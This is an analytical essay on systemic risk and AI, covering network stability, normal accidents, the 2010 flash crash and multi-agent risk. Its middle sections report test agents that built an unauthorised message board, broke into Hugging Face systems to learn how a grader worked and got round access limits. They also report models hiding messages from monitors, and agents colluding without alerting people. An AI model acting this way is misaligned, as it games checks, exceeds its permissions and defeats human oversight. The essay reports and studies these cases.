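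In these models, extra links can lower or raise risk, depending on how the network is arranged, how strong the links are and how large the shock is, so the models don't support a general rule that more interactions mean more risk. Across the banking and cascade models, though, links that absorb common, small shocks can spread rare, large ones further. A society that judged its networks by how well they handled small shocks could therefore keep adding links while becoming more exposed to large ones.

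### Accidents nobody has time to stop

None of these models includes an operator who might notice a fault and step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow put operators at the centre of *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He sorted systems by two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers didn't plan and its operators can't readily see. It has tight coupling if one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene.

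At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The operators concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was small, but together they misled the operators while the reactor overheated.

Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable only in systems with both properties. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department takes months to reach another, if it ever does. A dam can fail quickly, but in ways that engineers understand. He argued that some serious accidents in a system with both properties are "normal", meaning that they follow from the design even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds parts that can interact. He also saw a dilemma over who should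 be in charge, because people on the spot need to improvise when faults are complex, but tight coupling requires drilled responses under central command, and an organisation can't easily have both.

This supports the third claim better than a count of links does, because it identifies which interactions are dangerous. But Perrow concluded that the danger of dense, fast systems was a reason to stop building some of them, not that people can only manage the risk. He recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricting some other technologies and improving the rest.

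Other researchers doubted that such accidents were inevitable. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These systems are complex and tightly coupled, yet the researchers found very few serious failures, which they attributed to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small errors. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found enough near-misses to side mostly with Perrow. Neither side can easily prove its case, because a good record might reflect skill or luck, and people often judge a system to be "complex" and "tightly coupled" after an accident.

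### From accidents to a fragile world

Dirk Helbing, a physicist who studies traffic and crowds, extended this kind of reasoning to the whole world in "Globally networked risks and how to respond" (*Nature*, 2013). He argued that worldwide networks have produced systems that people do not understand or control well. As links multiply and strengthen, these systems can become unstable without any outside shock, even when the people in charge are skilled, well informed and doing their best.

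Traffic shows how this can happen. On a crowded road, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder to be safe, and several cars later the traffic stops, although no driver has made a serious mistake. On an emptier road, the gaps between cars would have absorbed the disturbance. Traffic engineers can measure the density at which a road becomes prone to these jams, but nobody has measured a comparable point for the world economy or shown that one exists. Helbing proposed redesigning systems, including adding ways to disconnect their parts and making those parts more varied. That puts him on the side of managing risk, although disconnecting parts of a system does stop some of its interactions.

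David Manheim's "The Fragile World Hypothesis" (2020) went further and linked complexity to existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier proposed a "vulnerable world", in which some technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governance became much stronger. Manheim suggested that no single destructive invention may be needed, because technological progress could itself create a kind of complexity that makes civilisation fragile, and this might be inevitable.

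One reason a denser network can become less stable is that competition rewards efficiency. A firm that stores three months of spare parts has higher costs than a rival that stores three days' worth, until deliveries stop. If every firm stores only a few days' worth, each saves money but the economy as a whole loses its reserves. No firm bears the full cost of a general breakdown, so none has enough reason to prevent one.

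But complexity also creates substitutes. A country that trades with forty others can replace a lost supplier, unless the disruption is everywhere at once. People also learn from failures, and the reserves that banks and hospitals hold today partly reflect earlier crises. Even a worldwide collapse might not be existential, since books, tools and skilled people would survive in many places and could help civilisation recover. The hypothesis is also very hard to test. Watts's model shows that decades of calm are compatible with hidden fragility, so it's unclear what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

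The security researcher Bruce Schneier reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* he argues that technology makes the swings of history larger, so damage that was once local can become planetary. His example is fast air travel, which helped local outbreaks grow into the COVID-19 pandemic. He also expects methods of attack to develop faster than defences, until a small group could destroy humanity. This danger comes mostly from how much harm one actor can do with technologies such as biotechnology, rather than from density, so a powerful enough weapon would pose it even in a sparsely connected world.

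### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The American stock market is a fast, dense system, and its failure on 6 May 2010 is well documented. That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell almost 1,000 points, to about 9% below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the last, steepest part of the fall within minutes. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the sequence in a joint report that September.

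Prices were already falling that day because of fears about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against further losses. The program's target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

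High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They don't usually hold positions for long, so they soon began selling, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

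That figure shows why a count of interactions can mislead. The same contracts were passing back and forth among firms that didn't want to keep them, but the selling program treated the heavy trading as a sign of plenty of buyers. The number of trades soared just as the market was losing its ability to absorb sales.

The fall then spread to other markets as arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically because prices looked wrong, which left even fewer buyers. The only prices available for some orders were "stub quotes", placeholders that nobody expected to trade at, and shares in a few large companies sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

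At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The selling program kept running for several more minutes as the price rose.

This case shows both of Perrow's properties. Each program followed a rule that made sense to its owner, but the rules combined to cause the damage. The worst of it happened faster than a person could have understood what was happening.

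The cause remains in dispute. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected that the large sale was too small a part of the day's trading to explain the crash. In a 2017 study of the trading records, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash but made it worse. American prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who admitted in 2016 to placing large orders he intended to cancel, in order to move prices. All three explanations are compatible with a fragile market, since none of these factors should have had so large an effect in a sturdy one.

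The case is weaker evidence for the wider argument. The links between markets that spread the fall also spread the recovery, as traders bought whatever had become extremely cheap. No major bank failed. The crash shows that a fault can spread through a dense system in seconds, and that a five-second interruption may be enough to stop it.

### Breakers, modules and buffers

That interruption was a circuit breaker, a rule that halts activity for a set time when some measure crosses a limit. It reduces coupling but leaves density unchanged, since nobody loses a trading partner. The pause gives people and programs time to check what they are doing, and buyers time to return.

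After the crash, American regulators extended the idea by introducing a five-minute pause for any major share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced these pauses with moving price limits. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened on four days in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. Those halts totalled one hour, or 0.7% of the month's 143 normal trading hours, and trading that month was unusually heavy, so the breaker evidently didn't work by suppressing activity.

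Whether it prevented a worse fall is harder to know, because nobody can rerun that month without it. Badly designed breakers can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced one that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after 7%. Investors who feared being locked in apparently rushed to sell before the second limit. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it. A pause in one part of a linked system is also a shock to the rest. In the United States, almost 1,300 separate halts on 24 August 2015 left traders unable to value funds whose component shares had stopped trading.

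Modular design keeps most links inside groups and only a few between them. In May's 1972 paper, practically none of the random systems of 12 species with 15% connectance were stable. When the same number of links joined the species into three separate groups of four, 35% of the systems were stable. If the groups are independent, each is stable about 70% of the time. Some of the improvement comes from the groups being very small, since SC is 1.8 in both arrangements and May's formula treats them alike. Separating the groups also has a benefit that doesn't depend on their size, because instability in one group doesn't spread to the other two.

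The drawback of this protection is that separate groups can't share small losses, as the banking example shows. Texas had the same problem in February 2021. The state runs its own power grid, with few links to its neighbours, so a failure elsewhere is unlikely to spread to it. When a winter storm disabled many of its power stations, those links could bring in only a little electricity, and millions of homes lost power. A few links that operators can connect in an emergency and disconnect during a cascade may work better than either dense connection or near isolation, provided that somebody has the authority to operate them.

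Buffers are spare capacity, such as bank capital, stocks of goods or empty hospital beds. If each of the 20 banks had a cushion of $7 million instead of $5 million, their cushions would total $140 million. If all 20 were linked, a loss of $120 million at one bank would then bring down only that bank, without any bank having to lend less to the others. May's model gives a comparable result. With 15% connectance, the system of 100 parts was unstable because σ√(SC) was 1.16, above each part's self-correction of 1. Raising self-correction to 1.2 would make the system stable again without removing any links.

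Systemic risk can therefore change independently of the volume of interactions, so a society can make its networks safer without halting their growth. This favours managing the risk, but managing it takes continuing effort. In May's model, each doubling of links per member requires 41% more self-correction to stay at the same distance from the limit, unless the links become weaker. Owners who profit from growth will not necessarily provide that correction, as the grid model suggests, so managing the risk will often require a regulator who can compel them.

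AI fits this picture in some respects. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, expect faults to spread further from AI systems with many connections to other systems, and harm to be less severe from those that operate in closed settings. This is a reason to divide systems into modules, but modules protect one another only if they fail independently. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe how a single AI model can underlie hundreds of applications, so that one flaw appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. A hospital and a bank that use the same model could therefore fail on the same day for the same reason, even if they never exchange a message. Separating them would not help, but using different models might.

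## What happens when many AI agents interact

AI agents can influence one another directly, and agents built on the same model can share its flaws. A group of agents may therefore be more dangerous than the same agents working separately. Suppose ten agents each have a 1% chance of causing an accident. If they work independently, the chance of at least one accident is about 9.6%. Interaction adds risk if it raises that chance, or if it lets the group cause a kind of harm that no member could cause alone.

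Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call a group's behaviour emergent when nobody can deduce it from how its individual parts behave. Their examples are imagined scenarios, such as trading agents in an electricity market that start to behave as a herd. Such scenarios are useful for deciding where to look for dangers, but not for judging how likely they are. Experiments and one large accident offer better evidence.

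### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in one another's way. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result where at least one of them could have done better without any other doing worse. In collusion, agents cooperate where people need them to compete.

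To study miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to drive. One copy learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the US, and the other to the left, as in India. Another model described each traffic scene, and the two drivers chose what to do. The specially trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Each driver followed a sensible rule, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

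For conflict, they cite GovSim, a 2024 test in which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of AI agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. A made-up lake shows the difficulty. It holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to 100 tonnes. Five boats that each take 10 tonnes a month can fish forever. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and the third month's catch empties the lake.

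Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in groups of agents that shared a resource, such as the fish in a lake. Even with the best model, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. A single agent that owned the whole lake would have no rivals to outfish, so this danger does come from interaction. Yet more contact reduced the harm, since the groups managed their resources better when the agents could talk to one another.

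Some of the evidence on collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using automatic pricing software in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, Stephanie Assad and colleagues estimated that the software raised profit margins by 9% at stations with local competitors and by 28% in markets with only two stations. In the two-station markets, margins rose only where both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, so they could have misclassified some.

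Agents might also collude in secret. Sumeet Motwani and colleagues (2024) had one language model hide a message in ordinary-looking text for another model to find, while an equally capable third model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the older GPT-2 showed no such ability. Success rates rose when the first two models shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked.

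Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating, except when agents have to act within a split second. Conflict and collusion could get worse as models improve, because they arise from the agents' incentives. All of these results come from old models or software, so they are better evidence of how groups fail than of how often today's agents would. They are also weak evidence about the effects of density, since two drivers or two petrol stations are the smallest possible group.

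### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger group formed by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

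About 1,200 of the agents found they could leave messages for one another through a software service they all used. The service became an unauthorised message board, which they used to send over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They gained access to parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

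Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. Agents with such tasks looked for other ways to pass. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected an automatic grader to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. The board had helped spread the mistaken belief in this check, and hundreds of agents acted on it.

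The agents also divided up the work. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

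The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and METR warns that this analysis may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the group was. The group never found a general way to fool the grader in the period METR examined, and METR could not tell how much of the group's coordination helped it.

### Counting the links on a shared board

A group of 1,200 agents has 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 possible pairs. If all 70,000 messages had been sent privately from one agent to another, they could have linked at most 70,000 pairs, or just under 10% of the total. But any agent that visited the board could read its posts, so a single post could reach 1,199 others. The 10% figure therefore understates how exposed the agents were to one another.

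Connectance can be misleading here too. Suppose the board counts as a member of the network and each agent links only to the board. The network then has 1,201 members and 1,200 links, and its connectance is below 0.2%. That is extremely sparse, yet every agent is only two steps from every other.

A board also connects agents that never run at the same time. One agent gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget left. After 13 July, a new wave of agents found the board and adopted methods that earlier agents had left there. No agent could read everything, so actual exposure was lower than the maximum. The list of posts grew so long that some agents set up separate inboxes.

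### Density or the model?

The way the attack spread supports the claim that more interactions mean more risk. At first, about 20% of the agents on the board took part. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed that it worked, the share rose above 90%. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the attack was outside its task, but justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". One convincing demonstration was apparently enough to persuade most agents, so the attack spread more like a disease than like the fashions in Watts's model, and the density of interactions did not protect against it.

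Other evidence points to the individual model. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

The trouble also began before the agents had a message board. OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to get round the limits on its internet access. Four days later, another agent left a note asking for a file it needed, and such notes grew into the first message board. OpenAI erased that board on 6 July and restarted its tests the next day. By the evening of 8 July, agents had built a new one. The model's behaviour thus partly created the dense network, and the agents still tended to form links after OpenAI removed the existing ones.

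METR also had AI agents analyse why 100 of the attackers had joined during the busiest hour. The analysing agents found an interest in the grader in 97 cases. Only 25 of the attackers seemed to be following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 seemed to be helping the group. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, but they suggest that most agents were pursuing their own tasks.

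OpenAI had trained the research model during the months when agents could use the earlier board and reach the internet, so training may have encouraged this behaviour. But METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so the behaviour is probably not unique to that model.

The number of agents matters separately from the links between them. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way into another company's systems. Among 20,000 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. If the agents can communicate, others can follow the first one in and build on what it finds. The model's behaviour probably led some agents to attack Hugging Face, and the board probably raised the number to about 700.

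Communication also prevented some harm. One agent asked the board whether it should email a real researcher for access to some data. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea. METR found that ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did, but this one worked because another agent could raise it.

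### Slower routes through society

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and the agents clearly violated their instructions. Other writers worry about harm that builds up over years while each system does roughly what its owner wants.

In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, AI researcher Andrew Critch described "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue in much the same way whichever people, companies or machines carry out their parts. In his main story, companies use AI to automate management. Those that keep people in charge make decisions more slowly and lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until people can no longer follow what they do. Eventually they use up things that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. Shutting down one company makes no difference because a competitor takes over its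 role.

One objection is that the owners need drinking water too, so AI systems that truly served them would help them avoid this outcome. Critch's story requires that no owner can stop the process alone and that the owners fail to act together. This is the problem of the shared lake on a much larger scale. Governments have solved some such problems with limits that bind every competitor, so the outcome isn't inevitable.

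*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes an accumulative risk that combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each weakens society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. This can happen even if the number of links doesn't grow. In May's model, the stable system of 100 parts with 10% connectance would become unstable if its self-correction fell from 1 to 0.9.

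Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) study a similar pattern, which they call a "polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems become entangled and do lasting damage to humanity's prospects. They distinguish slow stresses, which make a system fragile, from the events that trigger a crisis. Crises can become entangled when they share a common stress, when one sets off another, or when there is feedback between systems. AI could plausibly be a common stress, for example on employment, elections and computer security.

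Common stresses matter because they make crises coincide. If three systems are independent and each has a 10% chance of a crisis in any year, all three will be in crisis together about once in a thousand years. If the same stress causes every crisis in all three, they will be in crisis together about once in ten years. Real systems lie somewhere in between, and nobody has measured how far AI moves them towards the second case.

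In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create and share it. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. These changes can reinforce one another. For example, companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence laws in ways that make it easier to replace more workers. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an existential risk because people might permanently lose the ability to change course.

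A comparison with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens shows why a government might stop listening to them. But the result also depends on existing institutions. Norway, for example, remained a democracy after it found oil. Retired people are another counterexample, since most of them do no paid work yet have considerable political influence. Still, they share families, votes and interests with people who do work, and it is unclear whether their influence would survive if hardly anyone worked.

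Density matters less to this argument than it first appears. A single company that supplied all the AI labour could have much the same effect as thousands of competing ones. People might even interact less with one another while total interactions kept rising, because machines would account for more of them.

### The danger from a single system

Interaction between AI agents may matter little if the main danger is one extremely capable system with the wrong goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because developers train AI models instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, nobody can be sure what goals a model ends up with. A system far more capable than people could then pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and people could not stop it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes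 how one system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.

If this view is right, the density of links among ordinary systems has little effect on the outcome. A sparsely connected world might slow a dangerous system down, since the system would need networks, factories or people to act through. But circuit breakers and separate modules would be weak protection, because engineers design them to contain faults, and a capable opponent would look for ways around them. Making the system's goals safe, or not building it, would be much more important.

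The main reply is that no system may ever get so far ahead. If several developers had models of similar ability, some models could help people detect and contain a dangerous one. That defence fails if the models collude. Many proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on one model checking another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that collusion could defeat them. In about 1,300 records of agents' work from the July incident, METR found only three to six agents that even considered alerting people, and none did. But nobody had assigned these agents to watch one another, so models trained to monitor others might do better.

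The distinction between one system and many also blurs when a developer runs copies of the same model. Copying a trained model is cheap, as Hammond and colleagues point out, so developers can spread the cost of training over millions of copies. If the copies have the same goals and cooperate reliably, together they may be as dangerous as a single system with all their abilities. They may also understand one another unusually well. In July, agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little information, and METR suggests that being copies of the same or similar models gave them a shared context.

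### Evidence that could separate the two views

Researchers could test how much interaction matters by giving a model the same impossible tasks under different conditions. The two explanations predict different results:

| Condition | If the model is the main cause | If interaction is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone for a long time | Serious violations are common | Serious violations are rare |
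| Many isolated copies | Each copy is about as likely to break the rules as a lone agent | Each copy rarely breaks the rules |
| Many copies with a shared board | The rate per copy barely changes | The rate per copy rises sharply |
| A few misbehaving agents among other models | The other models mostly keep to the rules | Many of the other models join in |

METR could not make this comparison with the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. There is a little evidence on the last condition. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the behaviour wasn't limited to the research model. But OpenAI had switched off Sol's safeguards against hacking, and the two models may have had similar training.

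A test of density itself would keep the model and the number of agents fixed and change only who could communicate with whom. A jump in violations once agents had more than a certain number of links would resemble the thresholds in network models. A steady rise would also support a connection between density and risk, but not a tipping point. If violations stayed the same, density would probably not be causing them, at least for that model and those tasks.

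Training records could also help. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants people investigating such incidents to check whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If OpenAI changed the training and the agents then kept to their limits even with a board available, the earlier training would be the likely cause. If models from several companies behaved well alone but broke rules once they could communicate, interaction would be the more likely cause, though similar training methods might still have given all the models the same hidden fault.

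The slower routes require evidence from outside the laboratory. Researchers could compare industries or countries that replace people with AI at different speeds, and check whether institutions become less responsive where replacement has gone furthest. If they did, even where each AI system did what its owner wanted, that would support Critch and Kulveit over those who think the danger comes from a single misaligned system.

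The single-system view is harder to test in advance because its supporters expect the worst danger from systems far more capable than today's. They would not be much reassured if current models behaved well, alone or in groups.

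## When safety can keep up with growth

Whether the danger comes from groups of agents or from one very capable system, AI's growth creates more occasions for something to go wrong, while better safety makes each one less dangerous. To manage the risk indefinitely, people have to improve safety faster than the occasions multiply, and a short calculation shows how much faster.

### The condition for lasting survival

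Suppose that the number of interactions grows at a rate g and that the chance of any one interaction causing a catastrophe falls at a rate d. Both rates compound continuously, so growth of 30% a year means doubling every 2.3 years. The hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. If it starts at h₀, then after t years it is

h₀e^((g − d)t)

Adding up the hazard rate over T years gives the cumulative hazard,

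H = h₀(e^((g − d)T) − 1)/(g − d)

and the chance of getting through those years without a catastrophe is e^(−H). If d is greater than g, H never exceeds h₀/(d − g), however long the period. The chance of never having a catastrophe is then

e^(−h₀/(d − g))

The next table is an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes a starting hazard of 0.1% a year and interactions growing at 30%.

| Rate at which each interaction becomes safer | Hazard rate after 50 years | Chance of surviving 50 years | Chance of never having a catastrophe |
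|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.8% a year | 23% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.1% a year | 95% | 0 |
| 40% | 0.0007% a year | 99% | 99% |

If safety only keeps pace with growth, the hazard stays at its starting level. The chance of survival looks good over 50 years, but it drops to 37% over 1,000 years and keeps falling towards zero over longer periods.

Freezing growth without improving safety has the same result, because the hazard from existing technology stays at 0.1% a year. But if safety kept improving during the freeze, even by only 2% a year, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 95%. Only the difference between d and g matters in this model, so cutting the growth rate by ten percentage points helps exactly as much as raising the rate of safety improvement by ten.

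Safety doesn't have to outpace growth from the start. If each interaction became 20% safer a year for the first 20 years and 40% safer a year after that, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be 87%. If the switch to 40% came after 50 years instead, the chance would be 5%.

The model assumes that the risks of different interactions are independent, which is doubtful when many systems share the same AI model. It also assumes that g and d are independent, although the network models suggest that more links can make each interaction more dangerous.

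It is also a strong assumption that the rates stay steady, because the chance of a catastrophe per interaction may never fall below some minimum. *Science and the Future*, a 2013 paper, includes such a minimum and concludes that the cost of safety eventually cancels the gains from growth. Suppose safety improves by 40% a year for 17 years, until each interaction is 1,000 times safer, and then stops improving. If growth continues at 30% a year, the chance of a catastrophe reaches one in two about 41 years after the start.

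Nobody knows d, and using an average guess overstates the chance of survival. If d is equally likely to be 20% or 40%, the chance of surviving 50 years is 61%, the average of 23% and 99%. Putting the average rate of 30% into the formula gives 95%.

### How flying became safer

Commercial aviation has kept safety ahead of growth for half a century. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra measured deaths per boarding, the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die on it. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024) gives their worldwide results:

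| Period | One death for every |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings |

The risk fell by about 7% a year, roughly halving every decade, while passenger numbers grew by about 5% a year. According to the World Bank, they rose from about 310 million in 1970 to roughly 4 billion a year by the end of the 2010s. At the death rate of 1968–1977, 310 million passengers would mean almost 900 deaths a year, while 4 billion at the latest rate would mean about 290. Total deaths therefore fell by about two-thirds despite the growth in passengers.

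The margin was only about two percentage points a year. The same rate of safety improvement would be far too slow for something growing at 20% a year, which is close to the recent growth of international internet capacity. With the same starting hazard of 0.1%, improving safety by 7% a year would leave a less than 1% chance of surviving 50 years.

Barnett and Reig Torra's figures stop in 2022. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted 244 deaths on board across 40.6 million flights in 2024, up from 72 deaths the year before. A single crash in South Korea caused 179 of the 2024 deaths. After a collision near Washington and a crash in Philadelphia early in 2025, Fortune (2025) pointed out that the yearly rate of improvement had not slowed over the decades. That June, an Air India crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board. Fatal crashes are now rare enough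 that one can account for most of a year's deaths, so it will take several more years to tell whether the trend has changed.

Aviation's success is also uneven. Between 2018 and 2022, the death rate per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the least safe group of countries as in the safest. The same kinds of aircraft fly in both, so training, maintenance and regulation probably account for much of the difference.

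Each flight has become safer, but deaths per boarding also leave out harm that the network of flights spreads elsewhere. Barnett and Reig Torra separately estimate that the spread of COVID-19 on planes led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. In the United States, most of those who died had caught the disease from someone who was infected on a flight. By comparison, accidents and attacks killed 153 passengers in the two safer groups of countries between 2018 and 2022.

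### Learning without a second chance

Barnett attributes the improvement to technology such as collision-avoidance systems, to extensive training, and to the work of regulators and accident investigators. After a crash, investigators recover the flight recorders, reconstruct what happened and publish the cause. Regulators can then require every airline with the same aircraft to fix the problem. They can also ground the aircraft, as authorities around the world did with the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Managing the risk of flying has therefore included temporarily stopping one model while the rest of the industry kept flying.

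This method only works if accidents leave enough people alive to learn from them, and an existential catastrophe would not. It also needs more data than we have. Even if the hazard had been 3.7% a year since 1945, there would be about a 5% chance of reaching 2026 without a catastrophe. Eighty-one years without one therefore can't rule out a hazard far above the 0.1% in the example. The record also couldn't have included extinction, because nobody would have survived to keep it.

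Near-misses are the best substitute for learning from disasters. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no deaths and gave investigators thousands of records to study. But small failures are useful warnings only if large ones have similar causes. An AI system that behaved well until it had enough power to resist correction would not produce such warnings.

AI also changes faster than aircraft. An airliner design may stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects passengers for a long time. AI developers replace their models within months, and a safeguard that works on one model may fail on its successor.

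### How much risk is growth worth?

If people can't learn by trial and error, they have to decide in advance how much risk to accept. The economist Charles Jones examines this choice in "The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" (2024). In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. Society can use AI for as long as it likes, then stop and keep what it has gained.

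It is best to stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Jones puts the value of a year of life today at about six years of consumption. That value rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and need extra goods less.

How quickly the value of a year of life rises depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times as high, but there would be a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk of extinction. If AI's yearly risk were 2%, society should stop once a year of life is worth five years of consumption, but it is already worth more than that, so society should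 never start using AI.

Jones also considers AI that extends lives by curing diseases. People would then accept much more risk, because AI could save lives as well as end them. In later work, published in 2025, he asks how much to spend on making AI safer. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a risk of death from COVID-19 of about 0.3%, which suggests that it would be reasonable to spend heavily to reduce an AI risk at least as large.

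Jones's 2024 model assumes that society can stop AI and that stopping it ends the danger, so it doesn't support the claim that AI can only be managed. It mainly shows that reasonable people can agree on the growth rate and the hazard but still disagree about when to stop, because they value extra consumption differently.

### When growth brings safety with it

Stopping may not be safe if dangerous technology already exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster growth can then reduce the total risk. In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, so the risk from each stage is roughly the hazard rate at that stage multiplied by the time spent there. If a stage with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year lasts 50 years, it carries a risk of about 10%. Passing through it in 25 years cuts the risk to about 5%.

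A world that stays at any stage with a positive hazard is certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine repeatedly returning the world to its 1924 state. The hazard was perhaps lower then, but people would have to survive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century each time.

This differs from the earlier formula, in which faster growth always raises the risk, because the two make different assumptions about where safety comes from. With growth at 30% and safety improving at 40%, the cumulative hazard over all time is 1%. If safety comes from technology itself, doubling the pace of progress doubles both rates, and the cumulative hazard falls to 0.5%. If safety improves at 40% regardless of technological progress, raising growth to 35% doubles the cumulative hazard to 2%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example of the second case, in which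 an acceleration lowers the chance of survival to zero.

AI safety probably depends on both technical progress and time. Researchers need advanced models to learn how such models fail, so some of their work has to wait for technical progress. Laws, treaties and trained inspectors take years to put in place, however fast the models improve. The more safety depends on these institutions, the stronger the case for slowing down.

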